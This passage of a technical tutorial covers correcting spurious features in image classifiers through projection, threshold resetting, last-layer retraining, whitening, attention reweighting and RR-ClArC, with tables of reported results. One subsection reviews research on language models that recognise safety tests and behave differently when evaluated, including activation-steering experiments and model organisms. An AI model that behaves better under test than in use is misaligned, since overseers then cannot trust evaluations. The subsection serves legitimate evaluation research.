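| Test set as collected, 95% aligned | 95.3% ± 1.3 | 84.1% ± 2.3 | −11.2 ± 2.3 |
| Aligned examples (950) | 97.7% ± 0.9 | 84.1% ± 2.3 | −13.6 ± 2.2 |
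| Conflicting examples (50) | 50.0% ± 13.9 | 84.1% ± 10.1 | +34.1 ± 13.1 |
| Both groups weighted equally | 73.9% ± 6.9 | 84.1% ± 5.2 | +10.3 ± 6.7 |

The intervals for the changes account for both models answering the same questions. On the conflicting examples, removal corrects about 17 answers and makes none wrong. Only these changed answers show whether removal helped, so a report should give both the number corrected and the number made wrong.

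Performance in use is best estimated from the column for the model that will be deployed. If that is the original model, the corrected model's results help explain the original's weaknesses but don't predict how it will perform. For deciding whether to apply the correction, the relevant figure is in the last column, in the row closest to the target population. The choice of row matters here because the correction has opposite effects in the first and last rows, and both intervals exclude zero.

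With real data, the developer would also report each group separately for each diagnosis, along with accuracy on artifact-free images. The ISIC data has no natural images of melanomas with a plaster, so the developer should leave that row empty. Results for pasted plasters should go in a separate row marked as synthetic, with a note on how closely the pasted plasters resemble real ones.

### Language models that recognise a test

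A language model may behave well in a safety test partly because it recognises the test. Developers have therefore suppressed that recognition inside the model and used the resulting score to estimate how the original model behaves in ordinary use, where no signs of a test trigger the recognition.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports such an experiment from 2025. The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent recognition of tests and steered the activations away from them one at a time. They gave the model 100 invented situations designed to elicit misbehaviour, and it misbehaved in none of them without steering. Steering reduced explicit mentions of testing for every direction. The misbehaviour rate with steering was 5 percent or less for most directions and 8 or 9 percent at most. Steering with ten random directions of the same size as the model's learned features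 produced no misbehaviour. Anthropic could not rule out that steering had weakened the model's reasoning or that the directions also carried information about ethical behaviour.

Controls were less reassuring in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Steering along one of three directions clearly reduced mentions of testing and increased misbehaviour. But five control directions, fitted from irrelevant sentence pairs such as a train arriving and a train leaving, changed misbehaviour by a similar or smaller amount. Some of the increase may therefore come from steering itself.

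Claude Opus 4.6 may recognise misuse partly by suspecting that it is being tested, and may do the same in real conversations, according to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Suppressing that suspicion would then make the model look worse than it is in use.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add type hints to Python code more often in tests than in deployment, so they could check steering against a known answer. Steering with a direction fitted before that training made the model behave in tests as it did in deployment. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a weaker result for another model trained to react to tests. Steering its activations changed its behaviour less than adding a sentence to the prompt saying that it was not being evaluated.

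## Choosing between removal, refitting the last layer and retraining

Removing an artifact leaves the rest of the classifier unchanged, including an intercept and weights fitted to data with plasters. A developer who can change more of the model could reset the decision threshold, refit the last layer, continue training the later layers, or retrain the whole network. The larger changes can correct more, but they need more data, and the network may learn new spurious features.

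### Resetting the threshold

The smallest step is to adjust only the intercept. Suppose training left the small model with an intercept of −0.5, so that after removal it predicts "mole" only when c exceeds 0.5. It then classifies 69.1 percent of moles and 93.3 percent of melanomas correctly, an average of 81.2 percent. Resetting the intercept to 0 makes both figures 84.1 percent.

Setting the threshold takes few examples. A developer can average the scores of artifact-free moles and of artifact-free melanomas, and put the threshold halfway between the two averages. In the small model, 50 lesions of each kind are enough to estimate this midpoint with a standard error of 0.1, and an error of that size lowers accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point.

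Using the midpoint as the threshold treats the two diagnoses as equally common and the two kinds of error as equally bad. If 89 percent of lesions are benign, as in the invented test set, the most accurate threshold for c is about −1.05. The classifier is then 92.5 percent accurate but finds only 48 percent of the melanomas. A medical threshold should therefore reflect the harm of a missed cancer as well as the number of errors.

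A new threshold doesn't change how the classifier ranks the lesions. If the classifier gives many artifact-free melanomas lower melanoma scores than artifact-free moles, the weights have to change.

### Refitting the last layer

Last-layer retraining changes the weights that turn the network's final activations into an answer. With 512 activations and two classes, that means fitting 513 numbers. The developer trains a network in the ordinary way, discards the weights of its last layer, and fits new ones on examples the network has not trained on, keeping all earlier layers frozen (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*).

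Kirichenko and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 as deep feature reweighting, and used a held-out set with the same number of examples from every group. They found that a network that relies on a spurious feature has often learned the core features too, but gives them too little weight in its last layer. In the small model, a refit could use the ignored feature c2 and reach the 92.1 percent calculated earlier for retraining.

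Collecting a balanced set requires group labels, but later researchers reported gains even from held-out sets as unbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues found evidence against their first hypothesis for why this works. The hypothesis was that training squeezes the activations of each class together around an average dominated by the largest group, and that unseen examples would not be squeezed in this way and so would allow a fairer boundary. On four standard datasets, the squeezing did not occur within the usual length of training and was still incomplete after more than three times as long.

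They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and for the refit. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the ordinary networks the held-out examples as extra training data. Refitting substantially improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and lowered it when the held-out set was less balanced.

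In the small model, this is because fitting the last layer to c and s gives the best weight for the data used in the fit, whatever the weight was before.

| Conflicting examples per 100 aligned ones in the refit | Weight on s | Accuracy, aligned | Accuracy, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.50 | 99.4% | 30.9% |
| 20 | 0.80 | 96.4% | 57.7% |
| 50 | 0.35 | 91.1% | 74.3% |
| 100 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

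The earlier gains came from balancing, though nobody had called it that. One method weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network assigns to the example's labelled class. With γ = 4, an example at p = 0.30 counts about 13 times as much as one at p = 0.95. Conflicting examples tend to have low p, so the weighting favours them without anyone identifying the artifact. It also favours mislabelled and unusually difficult images, which have low p for other reasons.

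Equal group sizes are not always best. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which negation words often accompany contradictions, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. According to earlier work cited by Hill and colleagues, this dataset needs more examples from the majority groups. A developer can tune the balance on separate validation data.

Bender and colleagues raise the more basic problem that small groups represent their members poorly, and that having several artifacts makes the groups even smaller. Two diagnoses and three artifacts form 16 groups. If each artifact conflicts with the label in 5 percent of images, independently of the others, all three conflict in one image out of 8,000.

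For the ISIC plasters, a balanced set would have to include melanomas with plasters pasted in. A developer could also refit on artifact-free images alone. Because those images contain no plasters, the refit neither rewards nor penalises a response to them, and the new weights may respond to plasters by accident. Keeping a verified projection in place during and after the refit reduces that risk.

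### Refitting after a removal

Removal and refitting can complement each other because removal blocks the spurious feature and refitting redistributes weight among the features that remain. Marks and colleagues switched off the gender features in their biography classifier, then refitted it, which improved its accuracy further. Such a refit can help even when gender matches profession in every biography it uses, since only evidence about the profession is left to predict the label.

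Refitting the last layer is risky when the removal is incomplete. Suppose a projection leaves a tenth of s in the small model. If the weights stay frozen, this trace has little effect, and accuracy is 86.4 percent on aligned examples and 81.6 percent on conflicting ones. Refitting on data with 95 percent aligned examples can multiply the trace by about 15, which restores its full usefulness as a predictor. Accuracy on conflicting examples then falls to 32 percent. Penalising large weights limits the drop, but refitting on a balanced set is safer.

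Even after robust training of the whole network, refitting the last layer on unbalanced data can undo most of the gain in worst-group accuracy. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) studied networks that detect blond hair in CelebA, where blond men are rare. Training that minimises the loss of the worst group gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.3 percent. When the network was then frozen and a new last layer fitted on the unbalanced data, that accuracy fell to 40.7 percent, almost the same as the 40.0 percent for a network without any robust training.

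Deng and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a training penalty for differences between the average activations of men and women with the same hair colour. The new last layer then reached 64.1 percent. A separate classifier could still identify sex from the activations 72.2 percent of the time, down from 92.5 percent. Anyone who shares a corrected network for others to refit should warn them that refitting may undo the correction.

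### What whitening and attention add

Even when fitted on suitable data, a last layer can rely on the wrong feature because of how the activations are scaled. Most fitting procedures penalise large weights, and a feature whose activation varies a lot needs only a small weight to influence the answer. If the activation for a plaster varies five times as much as the activation for a lesion's border, the plaster needs only a fifth of the weight to have the same influence, so its squared-weight penalty is a twenty-fifth as large.

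Whitening, the rescaling step in least-squares concept erasure, removes this advantage by giving every direction equal variance. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) applied it before fitting the last layer, without group labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 13.5 points compared with no preprocessing. It also rose significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. Adding whitening to deep feature reweighting helped on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two datasets.

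The method assumes that spurious features are the ones with high variance, which Holstege and colleagues name as a limitation. Their theorem suggests another limitation, that the spurious feature can keep substantial influence. The theorem gives the weights that the fit approaches when there are more activations than examples, which determine this influence. With 90 percent of examples aligned and very little noise in either feature, as in their simulations, the spurious feature has about 2 percent of the core feature's influence. With 95 percent aligned and the small model's noise in both features, it has 76 percent. Skin lesion data are probably closer to the second case, so whitening alone is not a reliable way to deal with a known artifact.

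A different limit arises when single activations mix core and spurious features. Before the last layer, many image networks average each map of activations over all positions in the picture. If a map responds to both the lesion in the centre and the plaster at the edge, the last layer can only keep or reject both. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, replace the plain average with a weighted one. A small attention module calculates the weights from the image's activations, and the researchers train it together with the last layer on a balanced set.

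One experiment tested the idea on pictures that join an everyday photograph to a handwritten digit, where only the photograph determines the label. Exchanging one half at a time showed how much of the change in the network's output came from the photograph. The share was 69.9 percent for the ordinary network, 81.6 percent after last-layer retraining and 95.2 percent with the attention module. A network trained on pictures with uninformative digits reached 95.6 percent, so the module came close to removing the digit's influence.

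The next table gives accuracy on examples where the usual correlation does not hold. The last column shows the results of training the entire network to minimise its loss on the worst group.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last layer refitted | Attention and last layer | Whole network, worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with digits | 67.5% | 75.6% | 79.0% | 78.9% |
| Spawrious | 89.2% | 94.6% | 98.6% | 95.0% |
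| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 73.3% | 74.6% | 76.7% |
| SpuCo Animals | 39.8% | 63.2% | 67.1% | 65.3% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 96.2% | 97.4% | 95.0% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 87.1% | 89.7% | 82.2% |

Attention beat last-layer retraining by 1.2 to 4.0 points. The smaller gains are not much larger than the variation between the three training runs used for each figure. Last-layer retraining alone beat robust training of the whole network on two of the six datasets and came within four points on the others, so it is sensible to try it before retraining the whole network.

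Chew and Wang found no gain over last-layer retraining on coloured digits, where the spurious colour covers exactly the same pixels as the digit. The attention module is much better suited to spurious features that are separate from the object, such as a plaster beside a mole, than to those that overlap it, such as a reddish tint or a reflection across the lesion.

### Fine-tuning with the artifact direction

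Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished network, usually for a short time. Anders and colleagues' companion method, Augmentative Class Artifact Compensation (A-ClArC), fine-tunes a network while adding the artifact to other classes. Inside the network, it uses the same formula as projection but takes the reference point z from examples with the artifact, so the edit moves an activation to the position typical of images with a plaster. After fine-tuning, the network runs without the edit.

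Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, in *From Hope to Safety*, object that fine-tuning with added artifacts may unlearn only part of the model's reliance on them. The small model suggests one possible reason. Suppose its score is 2c + 2s, moles and melanomas are equally common, and fine-tuning adds a plaster to every example, so that s is always 1. The weight on s then acts like an intercept, and gradient descent changes both by the same amount. Training ends at 2c + s − 1, with half of the weight on s remaining, because s never varies during fine-tuning. If the same share of each class has a plaster and the rest have none, the weight falls to 0. Anders and colleagues mention equalising the number of examples with the artifact across classes, which avoids the problem.

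Dreyer and colleagues propose a more direct method, Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC). It adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ × (g·v)²

v is the artifact direction, g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the activations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. g·v measures how fast the output changes when an activation moves along v, so the penalty trains the later layers not to respond to such movements. The layers up to the one where v is defined stay frozen, because training them would change the activations and v would no longer match the artifact.

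For the small model, with v = (0, 1), the penalty is λ times the squared weight on s. A badly fitted direction does as much harm here as in projection. With v = (0.9, 1), for example, a strong penalty pushes the weight on s to −0.9 times the weight on c, and a plaster again counts as evidence of melanoma.

Dreyer and colleagues compared the methods on hand X-rays with increased brightness, ISIC photographs with a nearly invisible pattern in the pixel values, ImageNet photographs with a timestamp, and CelebA portraits with shirt collars. In the first three datasets, they inserted the artifact into training images of one class. To test the models with the artifact present, they inserted it into every test image in those datasets and selected CelebA portraits with a collar. The following figures are averages over the four datasets, calculated from the published results.

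| Correction | VGG16, clean | VGG16, artifact | ResNet18, clean | ResNet18, artifact | EfficientNet-B0, clean | EfficientNet-B0, artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 52.8% | 80.1% | 53.6% | 83.2% | 54.7% |
| Projection | 69.7% | 62.5% | 74.8% | 64.2% | 64.0% | 43.6% |
| A-ClArC | 78.4% | 67.5% | 78.3% | 62.2% | 81.0% | 64.4% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.8% | 72.5% | 78.0% | 71.2% | 80.6% | 73.6% |

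On the test sets with the artifact, RR-ClArC beat A-ClArC in all 12 combinations of network and dataset. It beat projection in 11 and tied with it at 62.6 percent for VGG16 on ImageNet.

The averages for projection include four combinations in which it badly damaged the network. For example, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean ISIC images fell from 84.2 to 19.7 percent. In the other eight combinations, clean accuracy stayed within about one point of the original, and accuracy with the artifact rose from an average of 49.7 to 61.9 percent. Fine-tuning with RR-ClArC was less likely to fail and also gained more in those eight, averaging 69.9 percent with the artifact.

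Part of the advantage over projection may come from tuning. The researchers chose λ on validation images for each case, while projection had no setting to tune. They also applied every correction at the last convolutional layer, and projection might have done less damage at another layer. But they gave the networks ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning before projecting, so extra training in itself does not explain the difference.

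RR-ClArC can also limit the correction to one class. In the ImageNet experiment, timestamps had appeared in pictures of tench, a type of fish. Projection and A-ClArC made the network worse at recognising digital clocks and scoreboards, which share features with timestamps. Applying RR-ClArC's penalty only to the score for "tench" preserved accuracy on those classes. For VGG16, each RR-ClArC training run took about 20 percent longer than ordinary fine-tuning.

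### Training without the feature is no guarantee

Khani and Liang show that a model trained without the artifact can be less accurate than one trained with it, even when the core features determine the answer completely and contain no noise. A model retrained without the artifact is therefore not always the right standard for judging removal or refitting the last layer.

In the paper's simplest example, the target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + a × z₂, where a is a fixed number. The training set has one example, with z = (1, 0), s = 1 and y = 2, so it gives no information about how z₂ affects y. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the usual training methods pick the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without s, the weights on z are (2, 0), and their sum of squares is 4. With s, the weights on z are (1, 0) and the weight on s is 1, which lowers the sum of squares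 to 2.

Substituting the definition of s turns the second model into 2z₁ + a × z₂. By using the spurious feature, it has acquired a weight of a on the feature that it never observed. The true weight is 2 and the model trained without s uses 0, so leaving out s increases the error on z₂ whenever |a − 2| is less than 2. For a = 1.5, the predictions are:

| Input z | Target | Trained with s | Trained without s | s removed after training |
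|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 1 |

Post-hoc removal does worst. It leaves the weights at (1, 0), which were learned with s supplying half of the answer, so the model predicts 1 for the training example itself, where the target is 2. Fixing s at its training value of 1 instead of 0 would correct that prediction, but the prediction for the input (2, 0) would then be 3 instead of 4. Refitting the weights on the same example after removal would restore them to (2, 0) and correct every error that this example can be used to correct.

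If a is −1, the model trained with s is wrong by 3 on the input (0, 1), and the one trained without it is wrong by 2. Which model is better therefore depends on parts of the data that training never covered. Khani and Liang prove that leaving out s can increase the error even when the data are balanced so that s and y are unrelated in both training and test. Their result applies when there are fewer examples than features, as when a last layer with 512 activations is refitted on 200 balanced images.

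Khani and Liang found the same thing on a larger scale when they trained networks on 1,000 CelebA portraits to detect lipstick, with and without information about earrings.

| Portraits | Share of test set | Trained with earrings | Trained without earrings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
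| Lipstick and earrings | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Overall accuracy fell by one point, but accuracy rose by nearly 26 points for the worst group and fell by 11 for another. In a similar experiment with pairs of digits, the difference between the two kinds of model shrank as the training set grew, as one would expect if gaps in the data caused that difference. A toxic-comment detector also lost about a point of overall accuracy when the researchers hid words such as "gay" and "straight", but its accuracy on harmless comments became far more even across identity terms, with the largest difference falling from 20.5 to 1.8 points.

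Training without one spurious feature can also make the model rely more on another. Khani and Liang give an example with three core features, each with a true weight of 2, and two spurious features, s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. The single training example is again 1 on the first core feature and 0 on the other two. Training with both spurious features gives each a weight of 2/3. Training without s₂ raises the weight on s₁ to 1, which moves the implied weight on z₂ from −2 to −3, further from its true value of 2. Removing s₂ from a frozen model would leave the weight on s₁ at 2/3, but the prediction for the training example would drop from 2 to 4/3.

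On CelebA the effect was small. Without hair colour as an additional input, the lipstick detector's accuracy fell from 37.0 to 33.3 percent on people with earrings but no lipstick. When the researchers set the earrings input to whichever value was worse for each portrait, accuracy fell from 68.5 to 66.7 percent.

Training on unlabelled images can recover much of the lost accuracy. Khani and Liang used the model with the earrings input to label 50,000 more portraits, then trained a second model without that input on both the original and the newly labelled data. The second model reached 83.2 percent accuracy overall and 58.7 percent on people with earrings only. It keeps what the first model learned about sparsely covered features, but it can also repeat mistakes the first model made because of earrings.

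### When the whole network has to change

Full retraining is worthwhile when the frozen layers do not compute the core features that the task needs. Refitting the last layer on balanced data tests this with little compute. If the refit is barely more accurate on separate balanced images than removal with a reset threshold, the frozen layers offer little more that the last layer could use, unless their activations mix core and spurious features as described above.

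Retraining requires careful changes to the training data. Deleting every image with the artifact is simple, but it also discards the core features in those images. Pasting the artifact into images of other classes keeps them. Bender and colleagues generate the missing examples instead. Their method alters each training image so that the classifier assigns it to another class. A person or a program then checks whether the alteration changed the real feature. If it changed only something irrelevant, they add the altered image to the training set with its original label and retrain the classifier. Nobody needs to know the artifact beforehand, but the method requires a generator that can produce realistic images of the subject.

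### Which correction to use

Before choosing a method, a developer should check whether the artifact will still predict the label where the model is used, because suppressing a predictive feature can add errors. The table assumes the developer has already verified the artifact and its direction.

| Purpose | Data available | Access to the model | Will the artifact stay predictive? | Suitable choice |
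|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Images with and without the artifact | Answers only | Either | Leave the model alone and test it on groups and on paired images |
| Audit | The same, but few artifact-free images | Activations | Either | Projection as a diagnosis, reported beside the original model's results |
| Stopgap | A detector for the artifact | Answers only | No | Edit the artifact out, or send those images to a specialist |
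| Stopgap | Matched pairs, and some artifact-free images of each class | Activations, but no training | No | Projection where a detector finds the artifact, with the threshold checked separately for corrected images |
| Deployment | Labelled examples from every group | Last layer | No | Last-layer retraining on balanced data, with whitening as a variant to test |
| Deployment | The same, with the artifact beside the object | Last layer and pooling | No | Attention module and last layer together |
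| Deployment | Training data, matched pairs and a few conflicting examples for testing | Later layers | No | RR-ClArC, limited to the affected class if other classes need similar features |
| Deployment | Enough real, pasted or generated examples of every group | All weights | No | Full retraining, if a balanced refit has shown that the frozen features are inadequate |
| Deployment | A reliable estimate of how often the artifact matches the label at the site | Last layer or output probabilities | Yes | Keep the feature and adapt its weight to the site |
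| Deployment | Several sites, some without estimates | Any | Varies | Suppress it by the best method that access allows, and adapt only where an estimate exists |
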